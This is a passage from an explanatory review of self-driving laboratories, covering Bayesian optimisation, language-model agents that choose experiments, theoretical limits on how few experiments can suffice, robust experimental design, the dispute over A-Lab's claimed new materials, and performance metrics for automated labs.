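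The option to stop a sample early mattered as much as the extra data. In the fourth task, a version that modelled both stages but finished every sample did worse than standard Bayesian optimisation. In a simulated process, the method's advantage grew when the second stage cost ten times as much as the first.

These results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, because a molecule in a dataset can wait indefinitely, while a half-finished solar cell may degrade on the shelf and a robot needs somewhere to store it. In the time equation, abandoning samples lowers x, the average length of the physical experiment, and can do so even if the campaign starts just as many samples.

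### Adding what people already know

A Gaussian process that starts with the same prediction everywhere uses little of what a chemist knows. The simplest ways to add that knowledge are to narrow the ranges or choose the first experiments by hand. The model can also start from an uneven prediction, such as one from a simulation. If the recipe includes a choice of solvent, the program can describe each solvent by its chemical properties instead of its name, so that a result with one informs predictions for similar ones. Another method gives regions the chemist favours higher acquisition scores early in the search.

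Brunzema and colleagues argue that custom kernels are hard to derive and capture only a fraction of what experts know, much of which exists as text. Language models can read that text, and researchers have tried them in almost every part of the loop. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the surrogate model. The model receives past experiments as examples written in words and predicts the next result, with an uncertainty, without further training.

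A language model can also choose the experiments by itself, but its choices may then depend on its training rather than on the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) by shuffling the results that open-source models received while choosing genes to alter and molecules to test. The models did just as well with shuffled results as with real ones, and classical methods consistently outperformed them.

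Newer models have done better, particularly in combination with Bayesian optimisation. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models on two benchmark problems, a ten-setting search for a mixture that produces hydrogen using light and a simulated game of pétanque. Combining language models with Bayesian optimisation outperformed Bayesian optimisation alone. Language models working alone did best when they saw each result before choosing the next experiment, which suggests that they were learning from them.

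The results of a physical test were less favourable. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues gave a language model and a team of chemists 160 experiments each to find a good catalyst mixture, with 25 quantities to choose. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours reasoning, and the model took about one hour. But the model kept to a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that people found only when they checked its work. The chemists' best catalyst was more active on average than the best ones from two separate runs of the model. Reducing the deciding time, c, is not worthwhile if the experiments get worse.

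Brunzema and colleagues built Sara, an agent in which a language model chooses experiments with help from a Gaussian process. Sara can request predictions and suggestions, narrow the search ranges or override the optimiser. They tested it on four simulated chemical reactions with six settings each. Taking the median of ten runs for each reaction, Sara finished 0.3 to 1.8 points below the best possible yield, compared with 1.3 to 7.4 points for a standard optimisation package and 25 to 39 points for a language model alone.

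Sara's advantage came mainly from having a description of the reaction. On test problems with no description, it performed about as well as the standard package. The researchers wrote the simulated reactions themselves, presumably following the kind of general chemistry found in a language model's training data, so the gain might be smaller for a less familiar reaction.

### La Agente Óptima

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) went further by connecting such a system to real laboratories. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One language model interprets it, and another writes and tests a program to run the optimisation loop. The program then runs by itself, calling the first model back only when something goes wrong or the plan needs to change. A separate service stores every result and suggestion.

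The team tested this division of labour on a table of 1,728 measured reactions, with 60 attempts per run and three runs per design. The search first reached a 90% yield after an average of 25 attempts when one model wrote the program and another ran it, compared with 45 when a single model called the optimiser by hand in every round. Both designs used the same optimisation service, so setting up and running the search well seems to matter, though three runs are too few to measure the difference precisely.

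Five more tasks ran entirely on computers. In the largest, a search for laser materials, the fragments could combine into 462,672 molecules. The agent began with 360 simple ones, expanded the search to 2,592 around the best fragments, and completed calculations for 38. The other tasks had uneven results. A search for light-emitting molecules improved its main measure only from 0.227 to 0.223 electronvolts, because one of its random starting molecules was already close to the best. In a search for porous crystals to separate xenon from krypton, only 420 of the 2,800 combinations were valid. The agent found that the search was wasting effort on structures it could not build, and rewrote the problem as a list of compatible parts.

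The first physical test was to mix ethanol and a detergent so that droplets met a surface at an angle within one degree of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failure as 180°, the worst possible value. One early failure was a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare. The false reading made ethanol look harmful, and the next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. Two later measurements failed at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and the program also recorded these as 180°.

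The agent identified the mistake when it reviewed the results, and proposed a new campaign that kept the 18 valid measurements and treated failures as missing data. The best angle improved from 71.4° to 68.1° over 27 attempts, and a final experiment that the agent chose without the optimiser gave 67.8°. The agent concluded that those two ingredients probably could not achieve 65°. The two failed measurements were caused by a lamp that had shifted slightly, but a person discovered this and the agent never learned of it.

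The second physical test was a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor, with seven settings. The agent chose six varied starting experiments, the best of which yielded 30.0%. It then ran 14 experiments aimed at both yield and sparing use of chemicals and light, followed by three aimed at yield alone. The best yield reached 58.8%. Möller and colleagues compared this with an earlier campaign on the same equipment, in which people set up and supervised the Bayesian optimisation:

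| | Agent-directed | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield after 23 experiments | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with no yield | 2 | 27 |
| Cost, including the language model | €203 | €233 |
| Equipment time per experiment | about 89 minutes | about 33 minutes |

The agent-directed campaign was cheaper because it was shorter, and at equal length the human-directed campaign had the higher yield. This does not show that people search better, because the 63.9% result came from the human-directed campaign's starting experiments, before the optimiser had proposed anything, and the agent spent most of its experiments pursuing two goals. The agent's best recipe also made more product per gram of chemicals, excluding solvent. Möller and colleagues say that a single pair of campaigns cannot show which search strategy is more effective.

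The agent did not save equipment time either. Its campaign used the equipment for 34 hours, while 50 human-directed experiments at 33 minutes each would take about 27 hours. The figures are not strictly comparable because the agent's includes set-up and checks, and the agent also settled on slower reaction conditions.

The agent-directed campaign lasted 128 hours. The equipment stood idle for 94 of them, mostly at night and during a long stop to prepare hardware. The language models and their tools ran for 2 hours 16 minutes, so making them instant would have shortened the campaign by less than 2%. Not needing a specialist to set up and supervise the optimiser might save more time, by reducing set-up time, S, and human delay, h. Möller and colleagues did not measure the operators' time in either campaign, so the size of that saving is unknown.

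## How few experiments can be enough

Better software can bring a campaign closer to the minimum number of experiments needed to answer its question, but not below it. Part of this limit comes from counting the possible results. A series of n experiments, each with k distinguishable results, has only kⁿ possible sequences of results, and each sequence can identify only one answer. Each experiment therefore yields at most log₂(k) bits of information.

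### Ten bits, ten tests

In the phase-change example, each test shows only "above" or "below", so nine tests have 512 possible sequences of results, and no way of choosing them can reliably tell 1,024 temperatures apart. Ten tests are enough if each one halves the remaining range. Trying the temperatures one by one from the bottom could take 1,023 tests. At one test a day, that would be almost three years, compared with ten days for halving the range.

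Existing knowledge reduces the number of bits still to find. The chemist who was 90% sure that the change happens within the lowest 128 temperatures starts with 7.75 bits of uncertainty instead of 10, and so needs at least 7.75 tests on average. A computer can extract such knowledge from published data or a simulation without running a new experiment.

Noise raises the minimum. *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, a 2022 paper on searching and sorting with unreliable comparisons, treats the unknown position as a message and each test as one use of a noisy communication line. If a test is wrong with probability p, the most it can carry is:

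I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance that a test is wrong | Most bits per test | Average tests needed for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.029 | 344 |

High confidence in the answer takes a few more tests. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved how many a search among n options needs on average if its final answer may be wrong with probability δ:

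tests ≈ (1 − δ) log₂(n)/I + 2 log₂(1/δ)/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

The first term is the number of tests needed to find the answer, and the second is roughly the number needed to check it against its neighbours on either side. The formula becomes exact only for very long lists. For 1,024 temperatures, with tests that are wrong 10% of the time and a 1% chance of a wrong final answer, it gives about 24 tests.

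Getting near this limit takes some computation. The obvious strategy, running each of the ten halving tests nine times and accepting the majority result, takes 90 tests for the same reliability. A better one is probabilistic bisection, which Castro and Nowak describe step by step in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*. The program keeps a probability for every temperature and tests at the temperature with half the total probability on each side. With a 10% error rate, it then multiplies the probabilities on the side the result favours by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2. A wrong result moves probability the wrong way, but later results can move it back. Castro and Nowak report that this method works extremely well in practice, although the proofs cover a slightly different version.

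In this example, good software can reduce the number of tests from 90 to about 24. Eliminating most of the 14 tests still above the minimum of ten would require a more reliable instrument.

### Searching without structure

Now suppose that exactly one of 1,024 recipes works, and that a failure gives no information about the other recipes. The starting uncertainty is again 10 bits, and each test again has two possible results. But the first test has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so it yields 0.011 bits on average, whichever recipe is chosen. Every strategy that avoids repeats needs about 512 tests on average, so no AI, however capable, would do better than someone testing the recipes in alphabetical order.

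The two problems differ in how much one result reveals about the untested options. Learning that a material changes phase somewhere above 300 °C rules out every lower transition temperature, while a failed recipe rules out only itself. Fewer experiments are enough when the problem has a known structure, such as a single threshold or a smooth response. Computation can work out what that structure implies, but it cannot use one recipe's failure to predict another's result unless the chemistry connects them.

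Reliable prior knowledge, such as that from screening candidates by computer, saves the most experiments when each experiment provides little information, as in the search without structure. If a simulation correctly rules out three-quarters of the options (two bits of information), the temperature search shrinks from 10 tests to 8, while the recipe search shrinks from about 512 to about 128.

Sometimes a different physical experiment supplies the missing structure. If the 1,024 candidates are compounds, one of which blocks an enzyme, a chemist could mix 512 of them in one well and test whether the mixture blocks it. By halving the remaining candidates each time, the chemist could find the compound in ten tests, provided that mixing does not dilute it too much and the other compounds do not interfere.

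Many real problems fall between these extremes. Suppose a product forms only within a window of 64 consecutive temperatures out of the 1,024. Testing every 64th temperature finds the window in at most 16 tests, and six more locate its edges. If the window is only one temperature wide, the search again takes about 512 tests on average.

### When choosing the data pays off

Learning theorists have worked out more generally when active learning beats random testing. They usually study a rule that predicts one of two results, such as pass or fail, and count the tests needed to reduce the rule's error rate to ε.

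*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) showed that the number of tests needed depends strongly on the kind of rule being learned. To locate a single threshold without noise to within an error rate ε, random testing needs a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, while chosen tests need a number proportional to log(1/ε). At an error rate of 0.1%, ignoring constant factors, that is 1,000 random tests or 10 chosen ones. For a window with two unknown edges, active learning may not help at all. If the window covers only a fraction ε of the range, it could be in any of 1/ε separate places, and finding it takes tests in about half of them. If the window is wide, random tests soon land inside it, and bisection then finds both edges quickly.

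In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) measure this difficulty with the star number. Take a rule that predicts test results, and a set of possible tests such that, for each one, some rival rule disagrees with the first rule on that test and on no other in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set, in effect the largest unstructured search within the problem. It is 2 for a single threshold and about 2/w for windows that cover at least a fraction w of the range. It is infinite if windows can be any width, and also for a straight boundary between passes and failures when there are two or more settings.

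Without noise, a finite star number means that the number of tests needs to grow only as log(1/ε). If the star number is infinite, the hardest cases need about 1/ε tests, as random testing does. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into such worst cases, since they proved that active learning does help in the limit of high accuracy, often exponentially. Any particular window has a fixed width, so the number of tests needed to find it stops mattering as the required accuracy rises. But a laboratory that can run only 50 experiments may use most of them to find the window.

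Noise changes the picture again, and its effect depends on what happens near the boundary. Castro and Nowak derived the following rates for a single threshold, where ε is now the error rate in excess of the best possible rule's:

| Results close to the boundary | Tests needed if chosen | Tests needed if random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at a rate that stays clearly below half | order log(1/ε) | order 1/ε |
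| Approach a coin toss steadily | order 1/ε | order 1/ε^1.5 |
| Close to a coin toss over a wide region | approaches 1/ε² | approaches 1/ε² |

In the first row, noise adds only a constant factor, so the saving is still exponential. Castro and Nowak consider the second row the most likely in practice, because small errors in the settings blur a sharp boundary. In that row, active learning improves the exponent, so reaching an excess error of 1% takes about 100 tests instead of 1,000, again ignoring constants. In the third row, results near the boundary provide too little information for the choice of tests to matter.

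More settings raise both numbers. In the second row, the exponents become 1 + ρ/2 for chosen tests and 1.5 + ρ/2 for random ones, where ρ = (D − 1)/α, D is the number of settings and α is the smoothness of the boundary. For an excess error of 10%, one setting takes about 10 chosen tests or 32 random ones. Four settings with a fairly rough boundary (α = 1) take about 316 or 1,000. Choosing the tests cuts the number needed by a factor of about three in both cases, but four settings still take about thirty times as many tests as one.

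These results assume that the best possible rule is among those the program considers. Hanneke (2025) dropped that assumption in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* and proved that active learning still helps for every class of rules. Compared with passive learning, the main term in the number of tests is multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule available, so the gain is large when some rule is nearly right and small when every rule is poor. The number of tests still grows as 1/ε² when the best rule's error rate is fixed.

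### Limits on finding the best recipe

Bayesian optimisation has similar limits. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017) derived them in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* by considering a nearly flat response with a single bump, just high enough to matter, in an unknown place. If the response has to be smoother, the bump is wider and there are fewer places it could be. With D settings and a bump whose width is a fraction w of each setting's range, there are about (1/w)^D places to check.

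For the Matérn family of kernels, which allow fairly rough responses, the minimum number of experiments is proportional to:

(σ²/Δ²) × (B/Δ)^(D/ν)

Δ is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible result, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. B limits the size and roughness of the response, and ν sets its smoothness. The first factor reflects the repeated measurements needed to detect a small bump through noise, and the second is the number of places where the bump could be.

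Halving Δ multiplies the minimum by 4 × 2^(D/ν). With ν = 2.5, a common choice, that is about 5 for one setting, 12 for four and 64 for ten. The kernel used earlier to predict yields at different temperatures assumes a much smoother response. With it, the second factor in the formula for the minimum is a power of a logarithm, (log(B/Δ))^(D/2), so extra settings raise the minimum far more slowly.

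These bounds describe the hardest response that the smoothness assumption allows, and a real reaction may be much easier to optimise. But in the hardest cases, a new optimiser has limited room to improve on existing methods. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) reports that existing methods nearly match the bound for the smoother kernel, and that researchers have narrowed the gap for the Matérn family.

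Simulations suggest that, on easier problems, steeper responses require more experiments before Bayesian optimisation reaches its greatest lead over random sampling. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a review of speedups from self-driving laboratories, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five artificial responses with two settings. Each had one smooth peak in the centre, and only the width of the peak differed. The number of experiments needed to reach the greatest lead grew linearly with steepness, measured as the largest gradient anywhere with both settings scaled to run from 0 to 1.

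This increase is smaller than it would be for an unstructured search, because halving the width of a peak doubles its steepness but quadruples the number of places it could occupy on a two-dimensional map. The optimiser presumably did better because the slopes around the peak guided it, and a narrow peak in a flat landscape would give no such guidance. Noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed for the steepest responses, so a precise instrument is most valuable where small changes in the recipe have large effects. The optimiser's maximum lead over random sampling also grew with steepness, so optimisation helped most on the problems that took longest.

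### When the model is wrong

A program can use a problem's structure only through its model, and if the model is wrong, carefully chosen experiments can be worse than random ones. Suppose the temperature tests are wrong 10% of the time but the program assumes they are always right. It halves the range ten times and reports a single temperature with no uncertainty. The chance that all ten results were correct is 35%, so the reported temperature will usually be wrong.

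Rainforth and colleagues point out that Bayesian experimental design is especially sensitive to such errors because it uses the same model to interpret the data and to choose which data to collect. Suppose a reaction's yield follows a parabola across a temperature range, with 40% at both ends and 80% in the middle, but the program assumes a straight line. Measurements at the ends are the most informative for fitting a straight line, so the program keeps measuring there. The fitted line predicts 40% everywhere, with a typical error of 29 percentage points across the range, yet the program's estimate of its uncertainty keeps shrinking. A line fitted to many randomly placed measurements would lie near 67% and have a typical error of 12 points.

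*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) compares adaptive choice of measurements with random sampling in simulations of 100 measurements per run. Adaptive choice reduced the model's prediction error faster than random sampling when the model could represent the true curve, but led to worse predictions when the model was a straight line.

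Analysing the data later with a better model may not fix the problem, because measurements from the two ends of the range cannot reveal a peak in the middle. Rainforth and colleagues note that the way data are gathered also affects how well researchers can check a model or choose between models. One simple protection is to run a few experiments that the current model predicts will add little information. A single measurement in the middle of the range would give 80% where the straight line predicted 40%.

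Researchers have also tried to build caution into the design calculation. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the model's probabilities with a more forgiving measure of fit, both when choosing experiments and when interpreting them. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an imaginary opponent then changes the model in the most damaging way possible, within a fixed limit. The experimenter's best response is to give each result less weight:

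updated probability ∝ prior probability × (probability of the result)^α

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives the ordinary Bayes' rule. With α = 0.5, a result that is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under another counts as if it were three times as likely. The method also gives lower scores to experiments whose information gain varies widely between possible results.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. One compared two options whose results varied more than the model assumed. Setting α to about 0.1 reduced the typical error by a third compared with the standard method. The other fitted a straight line to data with more extreme outliers than expected, and the best α reduced the error by only 4%. Choosing good places to measure helped much more there, cutting the standard method's error from 0.68 to 0.26.

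In both tests the model was wrong about how much the results would vary but right about the underlying relationship, so the tests do not show whether the method would help when the model assumes a line and the true relationship is a curve. The experimenter also has to choose α before seeing any data. If α is too low, the program learns little from good results and needs more experiments, and Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can be too conservative.

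### More bits from each experiment

Because an experiment yields at most log₂(k) bits, measurements with more distinguishable results can also reduce the number of experiments needed. A calorimeter that heats a sample steadily while recording the heat flowing into it can reveal a phase change in one round, where yes-or-no tests would need ten. That round takes longer than a single test, which raises x in the time equation.

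Even a single number can carry several bits of information. A yield measured on a scale from 0 to 100%, with a standard error of one point, can carry about 4.6 bits. A full spectrum with 100 independent, equally precise readings could carry about 460. Real spectra carry much less because neighbouring readings tend to rise and fall together, and only the information relevant to the question is useful.

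Laboratories often discard part of what they measure. The coating laboratory Ada reduces its detailed maps of each film to one conductivity value for the optimiser. That value may be enough to find the most conductive film, but the maps could also show which recipes produce uneven films. Adesiji and colleagues describe AI-EDISON, a robot chemist that makes gold and silver nanoparticles and compares each sample's whole spectrum with a target. In a simulated test, it needed 25 steps to match the average result of 200 random ones. Both searches used spectra, so the comparison does not show how much the richer measurement contributed.

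Richer measurements could help most in problems like finding one working recipe among 1,024. A pass-or-fail test of a bad recipe rules out only that recipe. A spectrum of the same sample might show that half the starting material had reacted before the product broke down, which would give the chemist a reason to try a shorter reaction time next.

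## How an automated laboratory runs the loop, and where it stops

A measurement helps a program choose the next experiment only if the program interprets it correctly. Whether this had happened became the main dispute about A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab's attempt to make dozens of compounds in 17 days. The argument over what it had made lasted until 2026.

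### From a database to a powder

A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. The team kept compounds that were missing from the main database of experimentally known crystals and that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly stable. It then removed compounds containing rare, toxic or awkward elements and those for which it found a published synthesis, which left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 looked stable in air, and the final targets were the ones among them with readily available ingredients.

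For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five recipes. It finds the known materials most similar to the target and reuses their ingredients, much as a chemist would. A second model predicts the temperature for each recipe. A-Lab averages these temperatures for each target so that its recipes can share a furnace.

Robots then weigh the powders, and a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol and ceramic balls. The slurry dries in a crucible, and an arm loads the crucible into one of four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. Once the heated sample has cooled, another arm takes the crucible to a station that grinds the product for X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so the peaks in the pattern help identify the compound.

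A neural network compares the pattern with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds. It makes 100 predictions, each with a random half of its connections switched off, and the most frequent prediction is used. A second program checks this answer by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed mixture of crystals would give and adjusts the mixture until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A-Lab stops working on a target once it makes up more than half of the product.

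If not, an active-learning program chooses the next recipe. Solids tend to react two at a time, so the program looks for the pair that led to the unwanted product. It tests the ingredients at 300 °C below the predicted temperature to see which intermediate compounds form, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. It favours recipes whose intermediates can still release a lot of energy as they form the target. One route to the phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom for the final step. Another left 77, and its yield was about 70% higher.

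The program also skips recipes that lead to intermediates it has already recorded, since it can predict the rest of the reaction. This can remove up to 80% of the possible recipes. Even so, recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 targets that the team now counts as made. Active learning improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which those first recipes had produced nothing.

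### Seven hours in the furnace

For a recipe that needs 1,000 °C, the main steps take this long:

| Step | Time | Would faster computing shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the recipe | Computing time | Yes |
| Mixing the powders | 9 minutes | No |
| Heating to 300 °C | 2 hours 18 minutes | No |
| Heating to 1,000 °C | 47 minutes | No |
| Holding at 1,000 °C | 4 hours | No |
| Cooling to 100 °C | Depends on the furnace | No |
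| X-ray scan | 8 minutes | No |
| Interpreting the scan | Computing time | Yes |

A-Lab nevertheless completed 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day, because many samples were in progress at once. If a typical batch contained five samples, each furnace ran about one batch a day.

Better planning could still save some furnace time. The first stage of heating is slow, at 2 °C a minute, to give phosphate ingredients time to react before they evaporate. Batches without phosphates could perhaps heat at the later rate of 15 °C a minute, which would save two hours.

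Other changes would make the experiments longer. Szymanski and colleagues say that holding samples for more than four hours, with regrinding partway through, could give purer products. A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because of slow reactions. Two more targets formed when people reground the failed products and heated them to higher temperatures, which A-Lab's program had no option to do.

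### The disputed count

The 2023 A-Lab paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then led a detailed re-examination, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

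Much of their case concerns how atoms are arranged. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two or more elements share positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because standard calculations cannot represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. It can therefore list an ordered version of a compound that chemists have long known in disordered form, and this version will look like a material that nobody has made.

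Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that formed after people reground the samples, shows how to tell an ordered crystal from a random mixture. The predicted ordered crystal would give a peak near 21°, but the measured pattern has no peak there. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix at random in any proportion, and the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as the share of nickel rises, from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along that range, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms to each nickel atom.

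For some compounds, X-rays cannot show whether the atoms are ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony differ by only one electron and scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordered and disordered arrangements of the two give nearly the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues matched five of A-Lab's lead–antimony oxides to disordered compounds, related to the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had described in the 1980s.

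Their count of errors covers 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes:

| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray pattern is too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound is already known | 3 |

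Some compounds had several errors, and 35 of the 36 had at least one. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the phosphate that active learning had improved.

The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explain that they had used "novel" for materials that A-Lab's software had not met before, even if chemists elsewhere had already reported them. They also analysed the X-ray patterns again by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The totals changed as follows:

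| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

One compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, dropped out because it had been in the training data by mistake. That left 40 reported successes. The team confirmed 36 of them and found the other four inconclusive. A summary line in an online copy of the corrected paper still gives the old figures of 41 and 58.

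The set of 36 compounds in the correction differs from the set of 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. Their set includes the two that needed human help and leaves out seven in which the target made up less than half of the product. The correction's set consists of compounds that A-Lab made without human help, at any purity, and that passed the new analysis.

The correction also does not refute the main criticism. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product has the right composition and crystal structure, even if its atoms are partly disordered. By that standard, A-Lab can succeed by making a compound that chemists already know. The corrected paper supports the claim that robots can follow a computed plan and usually make roughly the intended compound, but not that they discovered dozens of materials.

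The same problem has appeared in later work. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a study by Prein and colleagues, who made 7 of 16 compounds from a database and found that 6 of the 7 had been reported before. It warns that a compound missing from the main crystal database may still have been reported in the literature, and that judging disorder from a powder diffraction pattern requires fitting both ordered and disordered models.

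### When the reading is wrong

Interpreting the results was probably the weakest step in A-Lab's loop. The robots mixed and heated the powders largely as intended, but the software could not reliably identify the products. These errors also affect later experiments, because A-Lab stops working on a target after a false report of success, and a false report of failure leads it to use more days of furnace time on a target it has already made.

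Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair aim for a demonstration, but anyone who wants to use the materials needs the better analysis. The correction appeared almost 26 months after the campaign paper, which reported 17 days of experiments. Much of that time must have gone on writing, review and waiting, but the delay still shows that faster experiments help little if nobody can agree on the results.

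Better software could fix part of this. *Dara* (2025) introduces a program that considers several possible explanations for each X-ray pattern, whereas A-Lab's software settled on one. But for pairs such as tin and antimony, the pattern contains too little information to tell the two elements apart, and a laboratory would need another kind of measurement. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Each would take more instrument time per sample.

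### A hundred times faster, with someone on call

A-Lab is still running, and in July 2026 Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* put its speed at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher, without explaining the comparison. If the figure refers to samples made, and A-Lab still makes about 21 a day, a human would make one every five days. That seems slow, since a person could also put eight crucibles in a furnace. The figure may instead compare the time from idea to answer, which for people includes waiting for equipment and for colleagues to analyse the data. In either case, the chemistry is no faster, so the gain has to come from less waiting and more samples at once.

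People still refill the powders, clean the sample holders and respond to faults. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in remotely, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Szymanski and colleagues reported an average fault rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half. If this means 3.9% of experiments, A-Lab would have a fault on most days at 21 experiments a day.

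### Measuring an automated laboratory

A single speed figure hides most of these details. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, propose that researchers report several measures, including these five:

| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | Which parts of the loop need a person |
| Operational lifetime | How long the laboratory can run, with and without help |
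| Throughput | Experiments or measurements per hour, including preparation |
| Precision | How much the results vary when the same experiment is repeated |
| Material use | Amount per experiment, including hazardous and expensive materials and cleaning |

Volk and Abolhasani divide autonomy into four levels. In a piecewise system, a person transfers data from the equipment to the software and instructions from the software to the equipment. In a semi-closed loop, the two communicate directly, but a person still has to do part of each round, such as taking a measurement. A closed loop runs its rounds without anyone's help. A self-motivated laboratory would also choose its own scientific goals, but they knew of none in 2024. A-Lab's campaign was a closed loop, apart from faults and refilling, because people chose the targets and the software did the rest.

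For lifetime and throughput, they ask for both the demonstrated figure and the theoretical maximum. One of their own systems, which runs reactions in tiny droplets, can run for two days without help before an ingredient degrades, or for up to a month if someone keeps replacing the ingredient. It can take up to 1,200 measurements an hour, but took about 100 an hour in a study of slower reactions. The coating laboratory Ada needed restocking every 40 to 60 experiments, so at two experiments an hour it could run for 20 to 30 hours without help.

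Precision affects how many experiments a campaign needs. Volk and Abolhasani ran simulated searches with six settings and found that noisier results led to worse recipes. They warn that high throughput often cannot make up for this. To measure precision, they recommend running a randomly chosen experiment between repeats, because equipment that repeats the same experiment several times in a row may behave more consistently than it would in a real campaign.

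None of these five measures would have caught A-Lab's main problem. Software that misreads an X-ray pattern the same way every time still has excellent precision, so researchers also need to check a sample of its conclusions against an independent method or a specialist's analysis.

Material use limits how long a laboratory can run before someone refills it and determines how dangerous a spill would be. The studies that Volk and Abolhasani pick out as good examples used 0.06 to 0.2 millilitres per sample. A-Lab makes several grams at a time, which uses more material but leaves enough to test in a device.

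### Measuring a reaction while it changes

Droplet systems are one kind of flow reactor. In a flow reactor, pumps push ingredients through a narrow, heated tube, and sensors near the end measure the product. Slower pumping increases the residence time, which is the time the liquid spends in the tube, so the reaction has longer to proceed.

The usual method is to set the pumps, wait until the output stops changing, and take one measurement. Reaching this steady state takes longer than the reaction, because the new mixture has to flush out the old one. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University said in AIChE's *Speeding Up "Self-Driving" Labs* (2025) that a ten-minute reaction requires a wait of 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement.

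In 2025 his group introduced a method that keeps measuring while conditions change. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (Alsaiari, 2025), a thesis by one of the lead researchers, describes how they used it to make cadmium selenide quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the colour of light they emit. The laboratory starts with a residence time of one minute and lets the output settle. The pumps then slow gradually, so each bit of liquid spends slightly longer in the reactor than the one before. Every three seconds, sensors record which wavelengths the dots absorb and emit.

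The pump setting at the moment of measurement does not show how long the liquid was in the reactor, because the pumps were running faster when it entered. Adding up the flow since then gives the correct residence time:

τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × e^(−αV_d/V_r) × (t + τ₀/α)

Here t is the time since the pumps began to slow, τ₀ is the starting residence time, and α is how fast the residence time set by the pumps increases. V_r is the volume of the reactor, and V_d is the volume of the tube between the reactor and the sensors. In this experiment, α was 0.6, and the formula gives about τ = 0.4 × (t + 1.7) in minutes. After 16 minutes, the pumps were set for a residence time of 10.6 minutes, but the liquid passing the sensors had spent only about 7 minutes in the reactor.

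The formula assumes that earlier and later portions of the liquid mix little as they move through the tube. The group used a coiled tube with regular bends to limit mixing, and used dye to check the flow. They then compared four of the changing runs with seven steady-state experiments at residence times of one to seven minutes. The wavelength and spread of the emitted light agreed to within 1%.

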